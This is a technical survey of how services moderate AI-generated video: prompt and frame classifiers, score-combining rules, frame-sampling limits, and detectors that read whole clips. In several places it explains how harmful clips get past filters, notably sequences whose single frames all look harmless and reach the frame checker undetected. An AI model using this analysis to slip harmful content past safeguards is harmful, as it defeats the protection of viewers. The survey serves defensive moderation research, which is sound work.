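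| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| At least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Only the prompt check caught | 8.8% | 10.6% |

The image check was stronger than the prompt check in both modes, but the prompt check caught many of the images that the image check missed. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 of the 685 images, and the prompt check caught 60 of those. In thinking mode, the image check missed 107, and the prompt check caught 49 of those.

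The prompt check's recall was much lower in thinking mode, probably because OpenAI trained that mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. Only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. The most blatant requests presumably produced harmless pictures, so a larger share of the rule-breaking images came from prompts that looked innocent. If video generators are trained the same way, their prompt checks will probably catch a smaller share of the harmful videos that remain.

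## Checking frames one at a time, and what this misses

A generator can produce harmful footage from a harmless prompt, so a service also needs to check the video itself. The cheapest way is to reuse a classifier made for still pictures. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, built a typical frame checker from publicly available parts. It works in four steps:

1. Choose some frames. Theirs takes 8 evenly spaced frames from a clip of 97, which lasts about four seconds.
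2. Score each chosen frame with an image classifier, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (unsafe).
3. Combine the scores into one. Theirs keeps the highest.
4. Flag the clip if the combined score is above the threshold, which they set at 0.45.

An unsafe clip can pass a frame-by-frame check for three reasons. The classifier may misjudge a frame, the harmful frames may fall between the ones checked, or the clip may be harmful as a sequence even though each frame looks harmless. A better classifier helps with misjudged frames and checking more frames helps with skipped ones, but neither does much when the harm comes from the order of the frames.

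### What three common classifiers look for

notai.tech's *NudeNet*, a free program, finds parts of the body in a picture and returns a label, a score and a position for each. Its 18 labels include exposed and covered genitals, breasts and buttocks, but also faces, feet, bellies and armpits. The program doesn't decide whether a picture is unsafe, so the operator has to choose which labels count. An operator who counted exposed male chests would flag most beach scenes. The default model works at 320 by 320 pixels, so it has very little detail to go on when a person is far from the camera.

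The Stable Diffusion safety checker came with a popular image generator and had almost no documentation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out what it does from the code. It uses CLIP to turn the picture into a list of numbers, then compares that list with 17 stored lists, each representing an unwanted concept. The comparison is cosine similarity:

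cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Each concept has its own threshold, and the checker blocks the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. Three further concepts represent children. If a picture resembles one of those, the checker lowers the other thresholds, which makes it stricter.

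All 17 concepts are sexual, so the checker ignores violence and gore and can't serve as a general safety filter on its own. It can also block harmless images because CLIP learned some strange associations. When Rando and colleagues asked for photographs of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15. It blocked none when they replaced his name with "Joe Biden" or "a man".

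Q16 covers much of what the other two leave out. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting built it to help people document large image collections (*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, 2022). It is named after a question in a standard questionnaire about datasets, which asks whether any of the data might offend, threaten or upset a viewer. Like the Stable Diffusion checker, Q16 starts with CLIP, but it uses two trained lists of numbers, one for acceptable pictures and one for inappropriate ones, instead of a fixed set of concepts. It gives each new picture the label of the closer list.

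The training pictures came from a database that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. Schramowski and colleagues used the 962 worst and the 712 best, and the best version of Q16 correctly sorted 96.3% of the pictures held back from training. However, they left out the 1,267 pictures with middling ratings, which are presumably the hardest to judge and which a moderator would also have to judge.

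Q16 is also designed to err on the side of flagging. It flagged about 40,000 of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard research collection, or one in thirty. That is reasonable if a person then reviews them, as Schramowski and colleagues intended, but a video service that blocked clips automatically would need a much higher threshold.

### Combining the scores

The strictest rule flags a clip if the classifier flags any of the chosen frames. Cao, Guo and colleagues use an equivalent rule, comparing the highest frame score with the threshold.

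*VBench++* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2024) uses a far more lenient rule to rate the safety of video generators. It runs NudeNet, the Stable Diffusion checker and Q16 on each frame and counts the frame as unsafe if any of the three flags it. The video counts as unsafe only if more than half of its frames are flagged.

Suppose a four-second clip of 97 frames shows a stabbing that lasts one second, or about 24 frames. Even if the classifier flags all of those frames, the clip passes under the over-half rule, which requires 49 flagged frames to block it. The any-frame rule would block the clip if the classifier flagged even one.

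The lenient rule makes more sense for comparing generators, which is what Huang and colleagues were doing. To check their method, they asked people which of two groups of ten videos was safer. A rule that overlooks brief violence can still rank generators roughly correctly, but that doesn't justify using it to block individual clips.

The case for leniency is false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless frame with probability p, and its mistakes on different frames are independent, then the any-frame rule wrongly flags a harmless clip with probability

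1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where k is the number of frames checked. The table uses p = 0.5% and adds a compromise that requires two flagged frames:

| Frames checked | Any frame flagged | At least two flagged | More than half flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.07% | Less than one in a billion |
| 97 | 38.5% | 8.5% | Practically zero |

A classifier that correctly passes 99.5% of harmless frames would therefore block more than a third of harmless clips if it checked every frame. To bring the share of harmless clips blocked back to 3.9% while checking all 97 frames, the operator would have to raise the frame threshold until the classifier wrongly flagged only about 0.04% of harmless frames, a twelfth as many. The classifier would then miss more unsafe frames. Requiring two flagged frames is a less drastic fix, although it misses any unsafe clip in which the classifier recognises only one unsafe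 frame.

Real clips are wrongly flagged less often than the table suggests because neighbouring frames look alike. If a classifier mistakes a pink sofa for bare skin in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next, so the false alarms are concentrated in a few clips. If all 97 frames were identical, checking all of them would wrongly flag 0.5% of clips, the same as checking one. The true rate is between 0.5% and 38.5%, depending on how much the frames within each clip differ.

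Neighbouring frames look alike, so a classifier that fails to recognise a wound in one frame will probably miss it in the frames around it too. Checking more of these frames therefore helps less than one might expect.

An operator can avoid guessing how alike the frames are by setting the threshold using whole clips. Cao, Guo and colleagues ran Q16 on 30 harmless clips, took each clip's highest frame score, and chose the threshold that about 5% of the clips would exceed. The method is sound, but 5% of 30 is only one or two clips, so the threshold depends heavily on which clips are in the sample. When the team repeatedly resampled the 30 clips, the threshold ranged from 0.28 to 0.88.

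### When the classifier misjudges a frame

Most of these classifiers were trained on real pictures, and generated frames may look different. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for still images. They used 158 unsafe keywords to search LAION-5B, which indexes pictures from the web, and Lexica, the website of AI-generated images that also supplied many of Pang and colleagues' prompts. Three team members labelled the results, leaving 10,146 usable pictures, 4,048 of them unsafe.

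The labels are a little uncertain. Qu and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.697 for agreement among the labellers, but Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) reported 0.47 in the preprint of *UnsafeBench* for the same numbers of pictures. Some of the classifiers' "errors" must be cases on which people would disagree.

Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are unsafe:

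F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The hypothetical detector from the first section caught 18 of 20 unsafe clips and raised 4 false alarms. Its recall is 0.90, its precision is 18/22, or 0.82, and its F1 is 0.86, where 1 is a perfect score on each measure.

| Classifier | Category | Real pictures | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | Sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
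| NudeNet | Sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Q16 | Violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Q16 | Hate | 0.641 | 0.336 |
| Q16 | Shocking | 0.630 | 0.836 |
| GPT-4V, a general-purpose model | Sexual | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| GPT-4V | Violence | 0.774 | 0.712 |

All of these classifiers did worse on sexual and violent content when the pictures were AI-generated rather than real. But Q16 was much better at recognising shocking AI-generated pictures than shocking real ones, and its average score across all its categories was slightly higher on AI-generated pictures (0.62 against 0.58). The real and AI-generated pictures weren't matched pairs, so one set may have contained harder examples of some categories.

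To find out why the classifiers failed on AI-generated pictures, Qu and colleagues grouped the mistakes by similarity. The kinds that stood out were nudity in a painted or otherwise artistic style and grids of several small pictures. To test both explanations, they took real unsafe pictures that the classifiers had recognised, restyled them as oil paintings, and also arranged them in grids. NudeNet, Q16 and another classifier trained on real pictures generally got worse as the painting effect got stronger or the grid got larger. The test began with only 17 pictures, but it is more convincing than the comparison between collections because the content stayed the same.

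Grids are probably rare in generated video, but cartoon and painted styles are not, so a service whose users like animation can expect its frame checker to do worse than it does on photographs. Photorealistic footage from a new generator might be easier to check than Qu and colleagues' images were, since most AI images people made a few years ago looked more like artwork.

The 2024 version of *UnsafeBench* describes NudeNet as a classifier built on the Xception network. The current NudeNet package from notai.tech finds body parts with a newer network, YOLOv8, so its results could be quite different from the figures given here.

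F1 doesn't show how many unsafe images a classifier missed, but Qu and colleagues also report this for hateful images. Q16 missed 30.6% of them and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed only 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. Running both would still have missed 58 hateful images, including some with neo-Nazi tattoos.

GPT-4V was also slow and expensive. It took about 50 minutes and $20 to check 1,000 pictures, so checking all 97 frames of one clip would have taken nearly five minutes and cost almost $2. That model is now several generations old, but the cost of using any large model still grows with the number of frames it checks.

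Training on AI-generated pictures helps. Qu and colleagues trained LLaVA, an open model that reads pictures and text, on part of their own collection. On AI-generated pictures it reached an F1 of about 0.79, compared with 0.60 for Q16 and NudeNet together and 0.67 for GPT-4V. Much of that test came from the same collection as the training pictures, which favors the new model. On a separate collection of AI-generated pictures, it scored 0.675, a smaller lead over Q16 with NudeNet (0.611) and GPT-4V (0.577).

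More recent general-purpose models also miss unsafe images. In *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 unsafe images, varying the harmless parts of the scene. Classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual images, depending on the classifier, even though nudity is the category classifiers have been trained on most. The researchers made these images to expose failures, so miss rates would probably be lower on an ordinary service.

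### When the checker skips the harmful frames

Even a perfect classifier can't flag a frame that it never receives. Suppose a clip has N frames, the harm appears in a burst of d frames in a row, and the checker picks k frames in such a way that every frame has the same chance, k/N, of being picked. On average, kd/N of the picks will land inside the burst. The chance that at least one does so can't be higher than that average, because every successful catch uses up at least one pick. Therefore

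P(catch) ≤ kd / N

If a checker samples 8 frames from a 97-frame clip, the chance that it sees any part of a 6-frame burst of unsafe content, which lasts a quarter of a second, is at most 8 × 6 / 97, or 49%, so it would miss at least half of such bursts.

How close a checker gets to the limit depends on how it picks frames. Random picks would catch the burst only 41% of the time, because two of them sometimes land in the burst when one would be enough. Evenly spaced picks with a random starting point reach the 49% limit. If a checker always uses the same positions, the result depends on where in the clip the harm tends to occur.

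This problem is easy to fix in a short clip. Checking every sixth frame means checking 16 frames instead of 8, and any burst of six frames will then include a checked frame. On the earlier assumptions, this raises the false alarm rate from 3.9% to 7.7%. Harm that lasts much longer than half a second will already appear in at least one of 8 evenly spaced frames.

If the checker always picks the same number of frames, it is more likely to miss brief unsafe content in longer videos. In a 20-second video of 480 frames, checking 8 frames catches a six-frame burst at most 10% of the time, and unsafe content might have to last several seconds before it is certain to be caught. An operator can avoid this by checking a fixed number of frames per second, but the number of frames to check then grows with the length of the video.

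These limits assume that the classifier recognises every frame in the burst. If it recognises a burst only 70% of the time, the 49% falls to about 35%.

### When no single frame is harmful

Suppose the person in the earlier example is stepping over the railing of a bridge. Played backwards, the same frames show someone climbing back to safety. Anyone watching would react very differently to the two clips, but a frame checker cannot distinguish them.

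Cao, Guo and colleagues turn this into a precise claim. Let V be a clip with frames f₁ to f_T, and let s(f) be the classifier's score for one frame. Two combined scores matter:

- b_sampled(V) is the highest score among the frames that the checker picks.
- b_all(V) is the highest score among all the frames.

Let h(V) be how harmful the clip is, from 0 to 1, to someone who watches it in order, and let τ be the checker's threshold. They define two "gaps", or sets of clips that a frame checker wrongly lets through:

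- The sampled gap contains clips with h(V) > 0.5 and b_sampled(V) ≤ τ. These are harmful, but the frames that the checker picked all pass.
- The strict gap contains clips with h(V) > 0.5 and b_all(V) ≤ τ. These are harmful even though every frame passes.

The highest score among all frames is never lower than the highest among eight of them, so every clip in the strict gap is also in the sampled gap. A clip that is only in the sampled gap has an unsafe frame that the checker skipped, and checking every frame would catch it.

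The proof that a frame checker ignores order takes one line. Shuffle the frames of V to make a new clip, V′. Both clips contain exactly the same frames, so they have exactly the same frame scores, and the highest score is the same:

b_all(V′) = b_all(V)

Because the two clips have equal scores, the checker must give them the same verdict at any threshold. If V is harmful and V′ is harmless, the checker will either block the harmless clip or pass the harmful one.

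Averaging the frame scores instead of taking the highest also gives both clips the same result. The share of flagged frames is the same too, so the over-half rule in *VBench++* also ignores frame order. Replacing Q16 with a better image classifier would change the scores, but they would still be equal for both clips.

The proof applies to a checker that scores every frame. A checker that scores only the frames at certain positions might rate a clip and a shuffled copy differently, because shuffling puts different frames in those positions. This difference is due to chance and doesn't help the checker recognise a dangerous sequence.

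Despite the proof that "no threshold helps", an operator could catch the dangerous clip by lowering the threshold until the checker flagged anyone standing near a bridge railing. This would also block the harmless clip and many tourist videos. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often such frames appear in harmless clips, which the proof doesn't address.

A model that is given the whole clip may still ignore the order of its frames. Cao, Guo and colleagues tested X-CLIP, a model that measures how well a video matches a piece of text, on 168 real clips of people performing actions. Its average score was 0.2429 for the original clips and 0.2430 after shuffling, so on these clips it was practically as insensitive to order as a checker that looks at one frame at a time.

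### How often harmful sequences get through

Cao, Guo and colleagues tested whether generators produce such clips, using prompts from two of Miao and colleagues' categories: sequential-action (unsafe only as a sequence) and coherent-contextual (unsafe once the viewer connects the elements). They used LTX-Video, an open generator, to make four clips from each of 52 sequential-action prompts and 71 coherent-contextual ones. They made several clips per prompt because the generator starts from different random noise each time, so the results vary.

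A video language model, Qwen2.5-VL, judged whether each clip was harmful by looking at eight frames in order. The results below are for the benchmark's own prompts, without any rewording:

| | Sequential-action | Coherent-contextual |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with at least one clip in the sampled gap | 17 of 52 (32.7%) | 0 of 71 |
| Prompts with at least one clip in the strict gap | 13 of 52 (25.0%) | 0 of 71 |
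| Clips in the sampled gap | 26 of 208 (12.5%) | 0 of 284 |
| Clips in the strict gap | 20 of 208 (9.6%) | 0 of 284 |

A user who tried a sequential-action prompt four times would therefore have about a one in three chance of getting a harmful clip past the frame checker. A word list that screened prompts before generation blocked only 4.0% of those in the two categories.

The 12.5% is the share of all clips that were harmful and passed the check, not the share of harmful clips that passed. Many of the other clips were not harmful, and the average harm score across both categories was only 0.22. The zeros in the last column are probably also due to the generator, which seldom showed the implied meaning on screen and so left little for the checker to miss. A better generator could make these numbers worse even if the checker stayed the same.

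Of the 26 clips that got past Q16, 6 contained a frame it would have flagged if it had checked all 97 frames. The other 20 would have passed even then. When the team included clips made from reworded prompts, 107 got past, and checking every frame would have caught 35. So for this kind of harm, most misses come from ignoring the order of frames, and a minority from skipping frames.

Four other open generators gave similar or higher figures. Each made one clip for each of 40 prompts, and between 29% and 46% of the sequential-action prompts produced a clip in the sampled gap. The comparable figure for LTX-Video is the 12.5% per clip, so it was not an unusually easy case.

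The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. As the team raised it from 0.28 to 0.88, the range that their 30 harmless clips allowed, the share of sequential-action prompts with at least one harmful clip that passed rose from 27% to 62%. The lower figure matters more here because it shows that harmful clips pass even when the threshold is strict.

Commercial services don't reveal their filters, so Cao, Guo and colleagues reconstructed one by combining a word list with Q16 and tested it on open generators. Their experiment doesn't show how many of the same clips would have got past OpenAI's system for Sora 2, for example, which also checked scene descriptions and audio transcripts.

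"Every frame passes" also means that every frame passes Q16, a fairly weak classifier on AI-generated violence. The team had Qwen2.5-VL examine 29 clips from the strict gap one frame at a time. It flagged 24.1% of the clips, so at least some of them contained a frame that a different classifier would flag. However, the team asked it whether a single image by itself showed an unsafe action "that emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames", and the literal answer to that is always no. A more sensible question might have produced more flags.

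### Testing the clips on people

The judge that called these clips harmful is itself a fairly small model, so the team also asked people. They recruited 110 participants and divided them into five groups of 22. Each group watched the same collection of 61 clips from the sampled gap and 64 harmless ones, but in a different form. The participants rated how strongly each item showed the harm, and a rating above 50 out of 100 counted as a vote to block it:

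| What the group saw | Gap clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The video in order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills in order | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| The video with its frames shuffled | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| The video in reverse | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

Shuffling a video's frames makes it flicker, so the block rate may have dropped from 70.6% to 16.0% only because people couldn't make out what was happening. But reversing a video keeps the motion smooth, and the block rate fell even further, so the direction of events evidently mattered to these viewers.

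The row for eight stills is the strongest evidence against checking frames one at a time. People could block most of the clips from eight stills, and the checker also gets eight frames from each clip. It fails because it scores each frame separately, and giving it more frames from the same clip wouldn't change that.

The low figure for single frames is less informative than it looks. Participants were asked about harm that emerges from a sequence, in the same wording used for the model. Someone looking at one still could reasonably give a low rating for that reason alone. Each participant also saw only one frame per clip, not necessarily the most harmful one.

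Cao, Guo and colleagues hadn't saved any of the videos made from the original benchmark prompts, so all 61 clips came from reworded versions. People blocked 87% of the clips that the judge had called harmful. The team applied that percentage to the main results, reducing 32.7% to 28.5% and 25.0% to 21.8%. This correction is reasonable if the judge is equally reliable on both sets of clips, but nobody checked whether it is.

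The last experiment tested whether a detector that reads the frames in order can distinguish a harmful clip from the same clip with its frames shuffled. The measure was AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means the detector always scores the harmful item higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

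The order-aware detector reached 0.74, ranking about three in four pairs correctly. The human participants' ratings reached 0.84. A frame checker that scores every frame gets exactly 0.50, because it always gives both clips in a pair the same score.

An AUC of 0.74 shows that the order of the frames contains usable information, but it is weak evidence of how such a detector would perform in a real service. Cao, Guo and colleagues used the same model to select the harmful clips and then to detect them, which they acknowledge is partly circular. The model also classified 54% of the shuffled gap clips as harmful, whereas a majority of viewers did so for only 11%. Users don't ask for shuffled videos, so an operator would need to know how often the detector flags ordinary harmless clips at a threshold that catches the dangerous ones, which the team did not measure.

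## Detectors that judge the whole clip

A detector that receives several frames in order still has to connect them. It may need to recognize that the man in the last shot is a different man from the one in the first, or that a knife in one shot is pointing at someone in the next. Some researchers convert the clip into a structured description of who is in it and what they do, then classify the description. Others train a video language model to judge safety and rely on it to connect the frames.

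### Turning a clip into a graph

VSG-Safe, the detector that Zhang and colleagues presented with their dataset, uses a structured description. Its design starts from three types of shot, which the team adapted from film studies:

- In a camera shot, one frame contains everything that matters, such as a naked person.
- In a continuous take, the meaning unfolds over neighbouring frames, as when one person punches another.
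- In a discontinuous take, or interrupted clip, the important moments are in separate shots with unrelated frames between them.

The paper's main example is a scene that shows a person with a knife, then the knife, then a second person, who never shares a frame with the first person or the knife. Each frame is ambiguous by itself, since someone holding a knife could be a cook, but together the frames show an armed threat.

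VSG-Safe represents the clip as a scene graph, a network in which each person or object is a node and each relation between two of them is a link:

Gₜ = { (vᵢ, cᵢ, aᵢ), (vᵢ, rᵢⱼ, vⱼ) }

Here vᵢ is the identity number of a person or object, cᵢ is its category, aᵢ is its set of attributes (such as "bloody"), and rᵢⱼ is the relation from i to j. The graph Gₜ covers everything up to frame t. For each new frame, the program inherits the previous graph, updates anything that has changed and adds anything new. In the knife example, this would work roughly as follows:

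1. The opening frames produce two nodes, person 1 and a knife, with the link "holds" between them.
2. When the knife appears alone, the program matches it to the existing knife. Person 1 stays in the graph despite being off screen.
3. When the second person appears, the program adds person 2 and links the knife to that person.
4. "Person 1 holds knife" and "knife towards person 2" together imply a further link, "person 1 threatens person 2".

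This depends on identifying each entity correctly across frames. Zhang and colleagues found that PVSG, an existing graph-building tool, could merge two entities of the same kind if they never appeared in the same frame. In this example, the two people would become one, and the victim would disappear from the graph. So they retrained the part of PVSG that outlines objects and had it compare each object with all the earlier ones. An object keeps its old number if the match is close enough and gets a new one otherwise.

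An image-and-text model called BLIP then lists the attributes of each outlined object. To find relations, the program condenses each object's path through the clip into one list of numbers, compares these lists, and keeps the pairs of objects most likely to be interacting. Another network, which receives the order of the frames, labels the relation between each pair. The program can also pair a person with themselves, so the graph can represent actions such as self-harm.

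The last stage is a graph neural network, a classifier in which each node repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. It has two channels because earlier research had found that attributes can interfere with information about structure. The attribute channel receives the categories and attributes, and which nodes are connected, but not how. The relation channel receives the categories, identity numbers and named relations. The classifier then mixes the two results:

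x = g · x_relation + (1 − g) · x_attribute

For each clip, a small network sets the weight g to a value between 0 and 1. A low g makes sense for a clip of one naked person, which has almost no relations, but the knife scene needs a high g.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the attributes from the graphs, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 79.8%, and when they removed the relations, it fell to 60.8%.

Producing a correct graph seems to be harder than classifying it. GPT-4o, given the same graphs as text, reached 99.4% accuracy, compared with 97.6% for the graph network. The graph network has only 9.7 million parameters, so it takes much less compute to run.

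### What the 97.62% means

Zhang and colleagues report an F1 score of 97.62% on their own clips. F1, which combines recall and precision, reaches 100% only when a detector makes no mistakes. The published percentages fit a test on 335 clips, 169 of them unsafe, in which VSG-Safe caught 164, missed 5 and wrongly flagged 3 harmless ones. Its recall was then 164/169 and its precision 164/167, which gives

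F1 = 2 × 164 / (2 × 164 + 5 + 3) = 97.6%

The team compared VSG-Safe with seven other detectors. Q16 and MHSC check single images. NSFW JS looks for sexual content, and a detector based on the ViViT video model looks for violence. CI is a commercial moderation tool from Tencent. UGCG-Guard and Qwen-VL use models that read both pictures and text. The table gives each detector's F1 as a percentage:

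| Detector | Camera shots | Continuous takes | Interrupted clips | All of the team's clips | Pang and colleagues' clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 91.6 | 30.4 | 37.6 | 53.5 | 38.1 |
| MHSC | 93.1 | 9.0 | 14.5 | 45.2 | 31.2 |
| NSFW JS | 65.0 | 34.4 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 50.0 |
| ViViT | 49.0 | 39.7 | 42.1 | 42.2 | 44.2 |
| CI | 89.6 | 32.5 | 34.7 | 47.6 | 41.3 |
| UGCG-Guard | 93.1 | 64.2 | 61.3 | 70.2 | 63.7 |
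| Qwen-VL | 98.6 | 78.3 | 73.7 | 81.4 | 52.1 |
| VSG-Safe | 100.0 | 97.4 | 96.2 | 97.6 | 78.5 |

The team's figure of 96.84% for cross-frame cases is the average of VSG-Safe's scores on continuous takes and interrupted clips.

VSG-Safe beat Qwen-VL, the strongest of the seven detectors, by 16 points, which is a large lead. Its average lead over all seven was 42.7 points, but weak detectors inflate that average. Half of the clips are unsafe, so a program that flagged every clip would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 66.7%. Five of the seven detectors had a lower F1 than that. Two of those five look for only one kind of harm, so they could hardly do well on a test that covers seven kinds.

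Zhang and colleagues also grouped the clips by where the harm lies. VSG-Safe caught every unsafe clip whose harm lay in an object, an attribute or a directly visible action, and 92.4% of those whose harm lay in an implied relationship, such as an armed threat. Qwen-VL's recall was 100% for objects and attributes, 84.2% for visible actions and 68.2% for implied relationships. UGCG-Guard almost matched VSG-Safe on implied relationships, with 90.3% recall, but it flagged so many harmless clips that its accuracy on these clips was only 63.5%.

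Among the seven harm categories, the team considers threats the hardest of those that involve a relation between people or objects. VSG-Safe detected threats with 92.4% accuracy. Q16 and MHSC did well on pornography and bleeding but scored below 20% on threats and close to zero on illegal activity. VSG-Safe occasionally made errors, such as mistaking a remote control for a gun.

### How far the test supports the figure

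To make the clips, Zhang and colleagues first studied real videos for typical patterns of safe and unsafe content. They took prompts from the public "Explore" and "Inspiration" pages of video generators, had an OpenAI model expand them, and generated 540 videos with commercial services such as Hailuo AI. They kept the 340 videos that passed a quality check, about 51,000 frames in total. Five authors labelled the clips separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

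The same people defined the three shot types, made and labelled clips to fit them, and built VSG-Safe to handle those clips. This is not improper, and somebody had to make interrupted clips because the older datasets had none. But it gives VSG-Safe a considerable advantage over the other detectors, which ran with their published weights or through their ordinary services, without any training on clips like these.

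A bigger worry is that Zhang and colleagues don't say which clips they used for training and which for testing. The results appear to cover nearly the whole dataset. If VSG-Safe was tested on some of the clips it was trained on, part of its 97.62% score would come from memorizing them.

The team's best evidence against memorisation comes from a larger set of 3,780 videos. VSG-Safe was 94.6% accurate on the 3,007 videos that contain objects, attributes or relations missing from the original dataset, and 96.8% accurate on the rest. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result. However, the team built the larger set by the same method, so it doesn't show how VSG-Safe would do on clips that other people had chosen and labelled.

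VSG-Safe's F1 fell to 78.45% on Pang and colleagues' dataset, which is a more independent test. Some of that drop is probably unfair to VSG-Safe, because many of the clips are blurry and the labels include distorted faces and political content, for which VSG-Safe has no direct equivalent. Even so, the drop shows how much a score can change when another team decides what counts as unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues also tested VSG-Safe on real footage. Its accuracy was 99.7% on a mixture of pornography and ordinary YouTube videos and 97.4% on a collection of violent and non-violent videos. Qwen-VL reached 98.4% and 96.8%, so VSG-Safe's lead shrank to 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points. This suggests that the graph helps most with harm spread across shots, and that a service whose unsafe clips mostly show plain nudity or fighting would gain little from it.

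That gain would also require much more processing time. VSG-Safe takes 0.124 seconds per frame, or about 19 seconds for an average clip of 150 frames, while Q16 takes 0.008 seconds per frame. If the program doesn't outline an object, the graph can't include it. Zhang and colleagues report no test on reversed clips, so their results don't show whether VSG-Safe can distinguish someone stepping over a railing from someone climbing back.

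### SafeWatch: written rules in, explanations out

A video language model needs no explicit graph. It converts frames and text into tokens, small units of input that it processes together, and then writes an answer. SafeWatch, the policy-based detector from Chen and colleagues, is a model of this kind. It works in four steps:

1. A small network divides the video into events, and SafeWatch takes one frame from each.
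2. SafeWatch processes each written policy separately. Language models often give more weight to rules that come late in a long list, so SafeWatch places every policy at the same distance from the video, which makes their order irrelevant.
3. For each policy, it calculates how relevant each visual token is and discards the least relevant ones.
4. It writes a description of the video, a yes or no for each policy, and an explanation of any violation.

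Discarding visual tokens saves computation, and performance dropped by less than 1% even when Chen and colleagues removed 90% of them. The full SafeWatch process took an average of 3.9 seconds per video on real footage, compared with 4.3 seconds for InternVL2-8B, the general-purpose model it is based on.

Taking one frame per event is riskier. Chen and colleagues chose this rule because unsafe behaviour usually looks much the same throughout an event, and it worked well on their data. But if the network treated a four-second clip of someone stepping over a railing as one event, SafeWatch would receive a single frame and have no more information about the order in which things happened than a frame checker has.

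The explanations could help a human reviewer decide whether to trust a flag. People rated them 8.2 out of 10 on average for correctness and adherence to the policy, compared with 7.6 for GPT-4o's.

Chen and colleagues needed labels for about two million videos, too many to label by hand, so they used a group of AI models. One model proposed a label and an explanation, others argued for or against it, and a stronger model decided whether they agreed. People checked only a sample from each batch. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) later reported several mistakes in a random sample of the training videos, including a video with unverified medical claims that the models had labelled safe.

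In Chen and colleagues' own test on AI-generated videos, SafeWatch averaged 72.0% across six categories, compared with 44.8% for GPT-4o. Its weakest category was abuse, at 53.3%, compared with 71.3% on real footage. The researchers attribute the drop to generators that couldn't depict abuse clearly. If so, better generators might make these clips easier to judge.

### SafeLens: a quick check, then slower reasoning

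SafeLens, a detector by Nahin and colleagues, saves time by reasoning only about difficult clips. It first passes the video and the policies once through a small video language model. A small classifier called a probe then uses the model's internal numbers, rather than a written answer, to give a probability for "safe" and for each of six kinds of harm. This takes about 0.04 seconds.

If the highest probability is at least 0.9, SafeLens accepts that class and stops. Otherwise, another model writes a caption for each frame. The video language model then receives the video, the policies, the captions and the probe's probabilities, and writes out its reasoning before classifying the clip. This stage takes about 5 seconds, but most clips skip it, so the average time per clip is 1.76 seconds.

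The 0.9 threshold controls the trade-off between speed and accuracy. On the real videos that Nahin and colleagues used to choose it, the probe settled 67.4% of cases, and 94.9% of those verdicts were correct. The rest were wrong, and those clips were not checked again. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe would settle 96.9% of cases, but only 85.7% of its verdicts would be correct.

Nahin and colleagues trained SafeLens on about 48,000 of SafeWatch's videos, after trying to remove the badly labelled ones. They estimated whether training on each video would reduce or increase the model's errors on a separate set, and dropped those that seemed to increase them. This filtering raised average accuracy on AI-generated videos from 73.9% to 76.7%.

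The table shows the percentage of AI-generated clips in each class that each model classified correctly:

| Class | Clips | SafeLens | SafeWatch | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 78 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 86.8 |
| Abuse | 46 | 62.3 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 22.5 |
| Violence | 67 | 65.7 | 71.1 | 84.1 | 73.1 |
| Misinformation | 75 | 76.4 | 50.2 | 16.4 | 25.3 |
| Illegal activities | 26 | 70.5 | 23.1 | 52.6 | 51.3 |
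| Extremism, including gore | 98 | 89.8 | 62.9 | 47.6 | 64.6 |
| Safe | 145 | 79.5 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 88.5 |
| Average of the classes | | 76.7 | 59.5 | 59.1 | 58.9 |

SafeLens was weakest on abuse and violence, and it did worse than the other three on violence. SafeWatch was weakest on illegal activities, but that class has only 26 clips, so each one changes the score by almost four percentage points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were weakest on misinformation and abuse.

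These figures probably understate recall, perhaps by a lot for abuse. The instructions allowed only one category per video, so a model that flagged a clip under the wrong category apparently got no credit, even though a service would still have stopped the clip. The policies also overlap. A video of pupils beating up a classmate fits both "campus bullying", which belongs to abuse, and "fighting", which belongs to violence. GPT-5.4's high score on violence and low score on abuse may partly reflect a tendency to choose the violence label when both fit.

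Under misinformation, the policy lists "AI-generated content" among the things to flag, which, read literally, would cover every clip in this test. A model trained on SafeWatch's labels can learn what the labellers meant in practice, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini had only the policy's text.

The row for safe clips is easier to interpret because any category given to a harmless clip is a false alarm. SafeLens wrongly flagged 20.5% of them, compared with 9.2% for both SafeWatch and GPT-5.4. SafeLens therefore catches more unsafe clips partly because it flags more clips overall, and a service with mostly harmless users might reasonably prefer one of the others.

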